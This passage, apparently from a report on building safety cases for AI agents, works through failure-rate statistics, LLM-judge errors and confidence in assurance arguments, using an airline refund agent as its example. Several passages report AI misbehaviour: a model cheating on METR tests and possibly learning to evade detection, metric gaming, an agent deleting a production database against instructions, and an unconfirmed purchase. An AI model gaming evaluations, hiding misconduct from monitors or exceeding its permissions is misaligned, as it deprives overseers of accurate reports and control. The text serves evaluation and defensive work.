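Ordinary software can measure many scope violations exactly, such as calling a forbidden tool, exceeding a spending limit or requesting a refund before the identity check. It is harder to judge whether the agent misled a passenger about the fare rules or whether an unusual action was part of the task. An agent that refuses every request commits no violations, so the airline should report violations together with the share of legitimate requests that the agent completes.

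Qi and colleagues treat these metrics as part of deciding whether to release an agent, so the airline has to choose its thresholds before it sees the results. It might require a complete trace and no more than one attempted violation in 1,000 sessions. Rabanser and colleagues say the requirements should get stricter as an agent gains autonomy.

### Errors in the judge and the answer key

Human reviewers can't read every record, so testers often use another language model to find violations. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to find violations and rate their severity. They acknowledge that the judge's reliability is a concern and list human-validated safety metrics as future work. Their comparison of safety between models therefore depends partly on how accurately a model from 2024 assessed the behaviour of models released up to two years later.

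When violations are rare, even a judge with a small error rate can flag more clean sessions than real violations. Suppose 1% of 10,000 sessions contain a violation, and the judge catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the clean sessions. It will flag 80 real violations and 198 false ones, for an apparent violation rate of 2.8%. If the developers then halve the true rate, the apparent rate falls only to 2.4%, and they might conclude that their repair had hardly worked.

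People can remove the false alarms by checking all 278 flagged sessions, but they would still miss the 20 violations that the judge overlooked. To find any of those, they would have to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions, and a sample of 500 would contain about one of them. METR combines automatic searches for cheating with checks by several human reviewers. This is slower but a better model for a safety case than relying on a judge alone.

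The model judge may also perform worst where the airline most needs help. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. Scoring those arguments is quite different from reading refund chats, but both tasks may lack a simple rule for the correct answer.

Benchmarks can contain errors. An earlier audit found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks substantially raised accuracy and improved calibration for nearly all the agents. An agent that confidently gives the correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, since an agent can fail a broken task in the same way every time.

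### Better scores without safer agents

Developers who know the metrics can improve a score without making the agent safer. They could train an agent to report its average success rate as its confidence on every task, which would make it look perfectly calibrated. They could also raise its consistency score by making it take its actions in the same order every time, even if the last action still contains an error. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for the scores could create a false sense of security, and that a consistent agent may still pursue the wrong goal.

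The model can also undermine the measurement without its developers intending it, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect it. But METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A falling violation rate is therefore ambiguous unless the testers also show that their detection still works, for instance by planting known violations in the records.

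The biggest open question is whether these scores predict harm in actual use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind three well-known failures before release. Replit's agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. But the researchers matched the metrics to these failures afterwards, when it is easy to find a metric that fits, and did not test whether the three systems had unusually bad scores.

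Rabanser and colleagues explain that their scores do not measure reliability in the engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. A general agent has no settled definition of failure or fixed distribution of tasks from which to calculate that probability. The calculation is easier for an airline's refund agent, because the airline can define a wrong payment and count the kinds of request that passengers send.

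A more convincing study would score many agents before release and then record their harmful incidents per 10,000 tasks. If agents with higher consistency or compliance caused less harm, after allowing for differences in tasks and permissions, an airline would have a reason to demand a particular score. Until a study shows this, the safest metrics are those that directly measure the harm that the safety claim is about, such as the value of wrong refunds.

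## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

An airline that tests its AI agent for wrong refunds will probably find some, but it may never see a rarer failure, such as a refund to a thief. If no such failure occurs, the tests put an upper limit on its rate, but the rate may still be above zero. The limit depends on how many independent tests the agent has passed.

### The limit from a clean record

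Suppose an agent fails each run with probability *p*, independently of every other run. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

A claim of at most one failure in 1,000 runs needs 2,995 runs without a failure at 95% confidence, or about 4,600 at 99%.

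The 95% is the chance that an agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 would fail the test, since such an agent has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 runs in a row. It is not the probability that this particular agent is good enough, which also depends on how good the agent was likely to be before anyone tested it.

Every failure raises the limit:

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Limit after 3,000 runs | Runs needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
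|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1 in 630 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1 in 480 | 6,300 |

If a company sees one failure in 3,000 runs and only then decides to continue to 4,700, it gives the agent a second chance to pass. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs now passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. The company should choose its stopping rule in advance. If the developers instead repair the cause of the failure, they have a new version of the agent, and strictly speaking its count of clean runs starts again at zero.

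An agent's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for the agent to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails on average once in 3,000 runs comfortably meets the claim, but it would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 28,000.

By these limits, the refund agent's tests were too small to show that it met the airline's requirements. In the first tests, the agent chose the wrong reason in two of 1,000 chats, which suggested a loss of £3,200 a month. The upper limit for two failures is 0.63%, or about 126 errors a month. At £80 each, these would cost about £10,000, which is above the airline's maximum of £4,000. To support its claim of at most one disclosure in 20,000 requests, the airline would need 60,000 chats without a disclosure, and staff ran 3,000. In general, to show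 that it should expect no more than one failure in a given period, a company has to test about three times as many tasks as the agent will handle in that period.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The calculation assumes independent runs, but testers often run the same task several times. In the Princeton study, for example, Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks five times. For an agent with no severe violations in those 130 runs, the upper limit on the rate of severe violations would be 2.3% if all the runs count as independent, but about 11% if only the 26 tasks do.

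Runs of the same task are correlated because they share the customer's request, the booking and the rules that apply to it. If the agent mishandles tickets bought with two cards, it may do so in all five runs of a task that includes such a ticket. If none of the 26 tasks includes one, running each task another hundred times wouldn't reveal the problem.

The right limit depends on what the claim is about. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces the agency's 2026 publication AI 800-3, which distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in a test) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The 2.3% limit applies to the agent's average failure rate on those 26 tasks. The 11% limit applies to the population the tasks came from, and it holds however strongly the runs are correlated, provided the tasks were drawn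 at random. A safety case normally needs the population limit, because passengers will make requests that aren't among the 26 tested.

The 11% limit is cautious, because it treats four of every five runs as worthless. Survey statisticians often use a compromise. If *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same task, 130 runs are worth roughly

130 / (1 + 4*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, that is 43 runs and a limit of 6.7%. The difficulty is that a test without severe failures contains no information about how severe failures cluster. Testers could borrow *ρ* from ordinary failures, but they would then have to argue that the two kinds cluster alike.

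NIST recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from one question to the next. On problems about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. Extra runs are therefore more useful for the fallacy problems, and new questions are more useful for the table problems. The statistical model often gives narrower margins of error than simple averages do, but it requires more assumptions.

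With a fixed budget, the airline would learn more about its failure rate from running 130 different tasks once each than from running 26 tasks five times each, but it would learn nothing about consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of testing and to have testers report worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures. A safety team probably needs both a large set of tasks run once and a smaller set run repeatedly.

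Official guidance gives little help with the limit itself. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft under discussion covers agents as well as language models, but it deals with automated benchmarks. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises third-party evaluators to check whether a test has enough items to detect the effect they are looking for. It does not cover how to interpret results, test agents or test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. A company with no severe failures in 130 runs would have to work out for itself what it may claim.

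### Why testing can't show extremely low rates

Halving the failure rate being claimed doubles the number of runs needed. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure used for catastrophic failures in airliners, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that one billion hours is about 115,000 years, and that 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century to complete them.

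Two papers from 1993 established that clever analysis doesn't remove this obstacle. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two supposed shortcuts. The first, the reliability growth model, predicts future failures from the rate at which programmers have been finding and fixing bugs, but they found that such models still needed an excessive amount of testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and decide the output by vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and checking for independence at that level takes about as many tests as measuring the joint failure rate directly. A company that uses one language model to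 check another has the same problem, especially if both were trained on much the same text.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what an assessor could believe about a system that had run without a failure. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* clean runs the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. A year without failures therefore gives only about even odds of another. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that adding evidence about the design and the quality of the engineering helps, but not enough to validate the failure rates required of some software.

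Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious crashes are much more common, so developers can measure their rate with far fewer miles.

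Software agents are easier to test than cars because a company can run thousands of copies at once without endangering anyone. For moderate claims, most of the effort often goes into deciding whether each run was a failure. If a reviewer needs two minutes per chat, the airline's 60,000 chats would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year, which is expensive but possible. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion chats would take 100 million hours.

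Such tiny rates can matter for widely used models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. A vendor that supplies a model to millions of customers can't ignore a failure rate of one in a billion, even if an airline that sends the same model 20,000 requests a month can.

### What prior evidence can add

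The even odds apply to an assessor who knows nothing except the test results. Usually the assessor also knows something about how engineers built the system. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and the tests then update it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the updated confidence that the failure rate *X* is no higher than a bound *b*:

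P(*X* ≤ *b* | *n* clean runs) = P(*X* ≤ *b* and *n* clean runs) / P(*n* clean runs).

A complete prior contains far more detail than anybody can justify, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of it, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Its result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with that statement, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

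Take that statement and suppose the company wants to claim at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the statement allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the agent is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After *n* clean runs, the company's confidence in its claim is at least

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ).

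This reaches 95% after 1,731 runs. The number depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

A company that starts at 95% confidence needs no tests, so whoever reviews the safety case should look hardest at where the prior figure came from. No number of clean runs helps a company with no prior evidence, because the least favourable prior then puts all the probability on failure rates above 1 in 1,000. A single failure also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero unless the company has further evidence, because the 80% prior probability might have been entirely on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out.

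Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more ambitious use. If assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely to be free of failure too. Most of that likelihood comes from the prior, because 95% confidence that the system is faultless already implies at least a 95% chance that it will survive any period. In the worst case, the *n* failure-free hours raise the chance of surviving another 10*n* only to about 96%.

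For the airline's payment service, engineers can justify a high prior by reviewing and testing the code that checks the identity and the card. Justifying 95%, or even 80%, for the language model would be much harder. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand a learned component well enough to do this. An earlier version's good record is some evidence, but the airline would have to argue that the new version resembles the earlier one in the ways that matter.

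*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when test runs may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, more clean runs can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence. For example, an acceptable agent whose runs are independent will eventually fail if the test goes on long enough. An unacceptable agent whose runs nearly copy each other will either fail straight away or keep succeeding, so a very long clean streak is more likely to have come from the unacceptable agent. An airline that runs the same few chats over and over has this problem.

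The airline can also start with a smaller claim, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Prior evidence and a modest number of tests support a claim about the first year, when few copies are in use. If that year passes without failure, its record helps support the next claim. Early users face a higher estimated failure rate, so the first-year risk has to be tolerable in its own right. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objects to bootstrapping from tests and accumulated experience alone but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence.

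### Testing the right mix of tasks

All these calculations assume that test tasks arrive in the same proportions as real ones. Engineers call the distribution of tasks and conditions in real use the operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby stress how demanding such testing is, even for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The test setup must reproduce the real environment, the profile must be accurate, testers must sample from it properly, and the check that decides whether a run failed must be correct.

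Suppose the refund agent chooses the wrong reason for 2% of tickets bought with two cards and never for other tickets. If 1% of requests involve two cards, the overall error rate is 0.02%, within the airline's limit of 0.25%. Then the airline adds a button to its website for splitting a payment, and two-card requests rise to 20% of the total. The error rate is now 0.4%, above the limit, although nobody has changed the agent. A safety case should therefore give separate error rates for the main kinds of request, so that staff can recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes.

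Random sampling from the profile is also slow. In 3,000 ordinary chats, only about 30 would involve two cards, and the airline would probably see one error or none. It could instead make half of its test chats about two-card tickets. Those 1,500 chats would produce about 30 errors, enough to measure the 2% error rate for two-card tickets fairly well. The test's raw error rate of 1% would be far too high as an estimate for ordinary chats, because two-card tickets are 50 times as common in the test. So the airline gives each error a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which brings the estimated overall error rate to 0.02%.

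This is importance sampling. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a case in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all the failures.

The estimate is accurate only if the weights match how often each kind of request occurs in real use. If two-card tickets actually make up 3% of requests, the true error rate is three times the estimate. Oversampling also helps only with failures that someone already suspects. If the airline had halved its sample of ordinary tickets, it would have been less likely to discover a fault with, say, refunds for infants.

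Stress testing is a good way to find the conditions in which a system fails, for example by sending the agent contradictory messages or interrupting it halfway through a refund. But the share of stress tests that fail isn't the agent's failure rate in normal use. To estimate that rate from the tests, the airline would have to estimate how often passengers create those conditions. For attacks this may be impossible, because a fraudster who finds a weakness will use it as often as he can.

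Simulation lets testers create rare situations at will, such as a child running into the road or a passenger who changes her story three times. Testers also need to justify using the simulated results to predict real performance. If a language model plays the passengers, an airline could compare simulated chats with real ones and check that its agent makes the same kinds of mistake at similar rates in both. The airline can do this for common mistakes, but there may be no real cases of the rare ones it built the simulator to study.

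### Estimating rare failures of language models

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can occasionally produce a harmful answer. Several papers from 2026 try to estimate how often this happens without waiting for a harmful answer to occur.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, begin with the current practice of sampling answers and counting failures. One study they cite reports no cases of one kind of misconduct by OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If those runs were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 930. They also cite the document OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, which reports 0.0% for attempts to get around a safeguard. A safety case would also need the number of samples to turn that percentage into a limit.

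Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they trained further to compare two secret codes safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand answers from the model before this extra training, and as many from the model after it, typically contained no failures. So nobody could tell whether the training had helped, and settling the question by brute force took a few hundred thousand answers. The ALE method is cheaper:

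1. Amplify the failure by reversing the effect of the training. If *M* is the original model and *N* the trained one, the amplified model gives each possible next word the log-probability log *p*_M + *α*(log *p*_M − log *p*_N), adjusted so that the probabilities add up to one. Setting *α* to −1 gives the trained model and 0 the original. Higher values make the failure more common.
2. Locate a value of *α* below the point where failures become so common that their rate levels off. The researchers do this by measuring how far the amplified model has moved from the original, which doesn't require anyone to label the answers.
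3. Estimate the failure rate there and extend it downwards. At *α* = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 answers. The word probabilities in those failures also reveal how steeply the logarithm of the failure rate changes with *α*, so the researchers can draw a straight line back to −1.

The estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement for 37 of 41 test targets. With about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

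The straight line is an empirical regularity, and a small error in its slope matters more the further the line is extended. Suppose the failure rate falls fivefold with each unit of *α*. Over the 5.5 units from 4.5 to −1, a rate of 12% would fall to about 1 in 58,000. If it fell sixfold per unit instead, the rate would be about 1 in 157,000. A company could check the line by direct measurement at moderately low rates, but it would have to trust the extrapolation at the rate it cares about.

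In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling instead. They adjust a copy of the model until it produces the rare event often, then weight each occurrence by how much less likely it was under the original model. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the work of adjusting the copy.

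The estimates are still rough. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true rate. If the estimate is one in a hundred million, the true rate could be about one in six million. A safety case that relied on the method would have to include this margin in its claim.

Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. The adjusted copy may learn to produce the event in one way and miss others that are just as likely under the original model. The estimate is then too low, even though the sample contains plenty of failures and their weights look stable. Reichherzer and colleagues saw something similar when they reweighted their amplified failures. Reweighting worked best for short expressions that could go wrong in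 only one way. On longer functions, where failures took several forms, its estimates were sometimes far off, and extending the line was safer.

Other methods leave the model unchanged and approach the event in stages. If one answer in ten reaches a first warning level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, the probability of reaching the fifth level is 1 in 100,000, but each stage is easy to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks the probability down in this way. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use signals from inside the model to periodically shift sampling towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the event. Both methods need a score that measures how close an answer is to failure, which may be hard to find if the failure is one wrong click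 after fifty harmless ones.

None of this yet gives the airline a failure rate for its agent. Yang and colleagues hold the input fixed, but passengers send thousands of different messages, and the agent's later steps depend on what its tools return. ALE needs the full word probabilities of two related models, which a developer has but a customer renting the model usually doesn't. The airline could ask its vendor to run this estimate on a sample of real refund chats. Otherwise, it must either pay for 60,000 test chats or make the disclosure claim depend on code that engineers can inspect, as with the restricted lookup tool.

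## Putting a number on confidence in the argument

To claim with 95% confidence that there is at most one disclosure in 20,000 requests, the airline would need 60,000 test chats in which reviewers found no disclosure. Even then, the 95% would account only for luck in the test, not for the chance that the test chats were unlike real ones or that reviewers missed a disclosure. Readers of the safety case therefore also need to know how likely the argument itself is to be right.

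Doubt about the argument can matter far more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose the airline is 90% confident in its argument, but if the argument is wrong, the agent might disclose data in every chat. The probability of a disclosure in the next chat could then be as high as 0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. If the airline can show by other means that the rate is never above 1 in 100, this probability drops to at most about 1 in 960.

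An author can also gain confidence by claiming less. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an engineer who is 90% confident that a function meets safety integrity level 3. With some extra modelling, the engineer might be 99% confident that it meets level 2 or better, which may be enough.

### From sensor error to a command to stop

Confidence is easiest to quantify when engineers can compare a system's output with the truth. Researchers at NASA Research Park quantified it this way for an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They calculated an "assurance measure", the probability that a system has a stated property, given the evidence.

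In the aircraft, a neural network estimates the distance from the nose wheel to the runway's centreline and the error in the aircraft's heading. A conventional controller steers by these estimates. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; first presented in 2019) starts by modelling the network's error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar images have similar predicted errors. It fits the model to 600 simulated images with known positions. For each new image, the model gives a predicted error and a standard deviation for that prediction.

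At noon in clear or overcast weather, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%. In fog or at 6 p.m., the standard deviations were noticeably larger, which could warn operators that the images no longer resemble the training data.

Even with an accurate network, the aircraft can leave the centreline if the controller steers badly. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, therefore estimated the probability that the aircraft itself is within 2 metres of the line. They used a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates a set of linked probabilities at each moment:

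1. The model divides the width of the runway into nine intervals.
2. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, uses the current image to give each interval a probability. The model trusts the image less if a detector flags it as unusual.
3. The model combines these probabilities with the aircraft's likely position a moment ago and the estimates by which the controller then steered.
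4. It adds up the probabilities of the seven intervals within 2 metres of the line.
5. It forecasts the position for about two seconds ahead. The researchers based this on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.

In one simulated run, the total was about 95%. The researchers treated the claim as false whenever the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%. They chose this threshold with their industry partners, using engineering judgement to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. Software then turned the assurance measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

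In some conditions, the assurance measure was much better than the neural network at detecting when the aircraft was outside the limit. In one test under overcast skies at 12:15, the measure identified 99% of these moments, while the network's own estimates identified only 1%. The measure also raised a false alarm in 20% of the moments when the aircraft was inside the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, it missed 20% of the violations. All the tests simulated taxiing at constant speed, so using the measure on a real aircraft would require further validation.

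The airline could similarly use labelled chats to train a separate model that estimates the probability that its refund agent has chosen the right reason. It could then send doubtful cases to a clerk before paying. This may work better than relying on the agent's own stated confidence, which was a poor guide in the Princeton experiment. Forecasting would be harder than for the aircraft because a passenger can change the whole conversation with one message, while an aircraft can't move far in a third of a second.

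### Combining sub-claims

The taxiing measure covers only one of the many claims in a safety case. Suppose a top claim depends on ten sub-claims all being true, and the author is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If nobody knows how the sub-claims depend on each other, the author can only add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% make 50%, so confidence in the top claim is at least 50%, and nothing higher is guaranteed. In general, for *n* necessary sub-claims with confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ,

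confidence in the top claim ≥ max(0, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ − (*n* − 1)).

When a top claim depends on ten sub-claims, each held with 95% confidence, confidence in the top claim could be as high as 95% if the same mistake would make all ten sub-claims false. Guaranteeing 95% confidence in the top claim without knowing how the sub-claims depend on each other would require 99.5% confidence in each one.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for every step, because the results fall quickly as an argument grows. They choose a rule according to how the sub-claims support the claim above them. Applied to the same ten sub-claims, their rules give very different answers:

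| Role of the sub-claims | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown | 1 − sum of doubts | At least 50% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product of confidences | 60% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible situations | Average of confidences | 95% |
| Each gives independent evidence for the same claim | 1 − product of doubts | Almost 100% |

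An author can therefore raise the result greatly just by choosing a different rule. Averaging is appropriate only if exactly one sub-claim matters in any situation, such as when each covers a different operating condition. It would be wrong for the refund agent's three hazards, because all three must be under control at once.

Independence also needs support. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. But if the author is only 90% confident that the two methods are independent and adequate, the result falls to 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that using two methods therefore has little benefit. I think the lower figure mainly reflects how cautious the calculation is,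 since finding out that two methods overlap shouldn't make either of them worse.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can directly represent dependence between uncertain quantities. It is a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those it influences and a table of probabilities for each one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a program and the answer key for its tests both come from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can make both wrong, so a faulty program may pass its tests.

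They assume a 99% chance that the specification is correct. If the specification is correct, the program has a 99% chance of being correct and the answer key has a 95% chance. If the specification is wrong, these chances fall to 50% and 2%. A correct program always passes with a correct key and passes half the time with a faulty one. An incorrect program passes 5% of the time with a correct key and 30% of the time with a faulty one.

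With these inputs, the program has a 98.5% chance of being correct before testing and 99.8% after it passes. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the starting assumptions. The more useful result is that an incorrect program would pass about 14% of the time, mostly because of faulty answer keys. An airline could use a similar network to examine what happens if its agent and the model that judges it both misread the same fare rule.

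Bloomfield and Rushby report 33% for an incorrect program, which can't follow from their printed table because its highest entry for such a program is 30%. The mistake does little harm to their point, since they made up the inputs and recommend the network mainly for exploring "what if" questions. Still, a reviewer should recalculate any confidence figure before relying on it.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

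A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there isn't any. Subjective logic separates these cases by giving each claim an opinion made up of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

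A claim without evidence gets (0, 0, 1), while 49 pieces on each side give (0.49, 0.49, 0.02).

The formulas are easy to apply to the wrong claim. The airline's original 3,000 clean chats would give a belief of 0.9993 that a single chat will be clean, but not the same belief that the agent discloses data at most once in 20,000 requests.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for carrying opinions through a whole diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. "Compositional" means that an author can build the opinion on the top goal step by step from the opinions below it. One rule covers goals that need all their sub-goals, another covers goals that need only one, and a third pools independent evidence for the same claim. Each link also has two opinions of its own, one on how credible the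 conclusion is if its support holds and one on how credible it is if the support doesn't hold. Assumptions work the same way, so a doubtful assumption can lower confidence in the top goal.

In one example, belief in three pieces of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) for the top goal. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top goal would be only 0.86, because the links in the argument add uncertainty.

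The example also has a weakness that Herd and colleagues don't discuss. One goal has no evidence, although the argument presents it as a second, independent source of support. Pooling an empty opinion with another leaves the other unchanged, so deleting that goal wouldn't change the top goal's score. A reviewer who looked only at the score wouldn't know that evidence was missing.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that pieces of evidence often aren't independent, for instance when several metrics use the same dataset. The number of link opinions that somebody has to supply also grows with the argument. They report that few practitioners use quantitative methods, mainly because of the extra work and poor guidance. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), only one respondent had a positive opinion of such methods. That respondent had used Bayesian networks and found that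 experts could provide useful estimates for them.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In a 2016 review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods. They published a shorter version in 2017. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used theories that separate belief from uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. When Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the inventors' own examples, nine of the methods gave implausible results. The other three had no suitable worked example to change.

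- **Good evidence can hide bad evidence.** In an argument about 21 hazards, they replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested it remained. The score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument.
- **The score can depend on how analysts count hazards.** When they merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, the 0.77 fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence were the same.
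- **A crucial doubt can have almost no effect.** In another method, confidence that the list of hazards was complete could fall from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%.
- **Separate summaries can lose the risk.** One method described the frequency and severity of failures separately. It gave the same result for two systems even though one had 100,000 times the risk of the other, because it didn't record which failures were severe.

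The counterexamples show that these methods can go badly wrong, but not how often or whether unaided reviewers do better. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on the inventors, who had little evidence to offer. One team had run an experiment with 31 students, and another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinions. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts reach similar scores for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system receive similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

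### Two replies

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have resolved every defeater, or accepted it as a negligible risk, and judged the argument sound. If confidence in the argument's list of hazards were only 0.1%, they would reject the argument without calculating anything. If it were 85%, their method would give 76.5% confidence in safety, and if it were 99.9%, the method would give 89.9%. These figures are more plausible than the original results.

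This answers the most extreme counterexamples, but it isn't clear how confident a reviewer must be to accept a claim as true. If the reviewer accepts one claim at 70%, averaging it with 20 others at 95% gives 94%, so the weak claim barely lowers the average. An author who reports an average should also report the lowest confidence beside it.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on how analysts count hazards. They call the counterexample contrived because arguments usually divide naturally into parts. A better answer is to weight each hazard by its share of the risk. If two equally weighted sub-claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises a simple average to 90.9%, but if the ten parts share the original weight, the average stays at 72.5%. The weights then need supporting evidence.

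One approach is to calculate confidence only for properties that engineers can measure. Asaadi and colleagues do this for a taxiing aircraft, where they can check the model against the aircraft's true position. The method gives no number for large parts of a safety case, including whether the hazard analysis missed something.

For the refund agent, I would combine the two replies. The airline can measure how often the agent chooses the wrong reason and report the result with its statistical limit. It has no comparable data on whether its list of hazards is complete, so rather than write "95%", it would do better to explain how the team searched for hazards, who challenged the list and which doubts remain.

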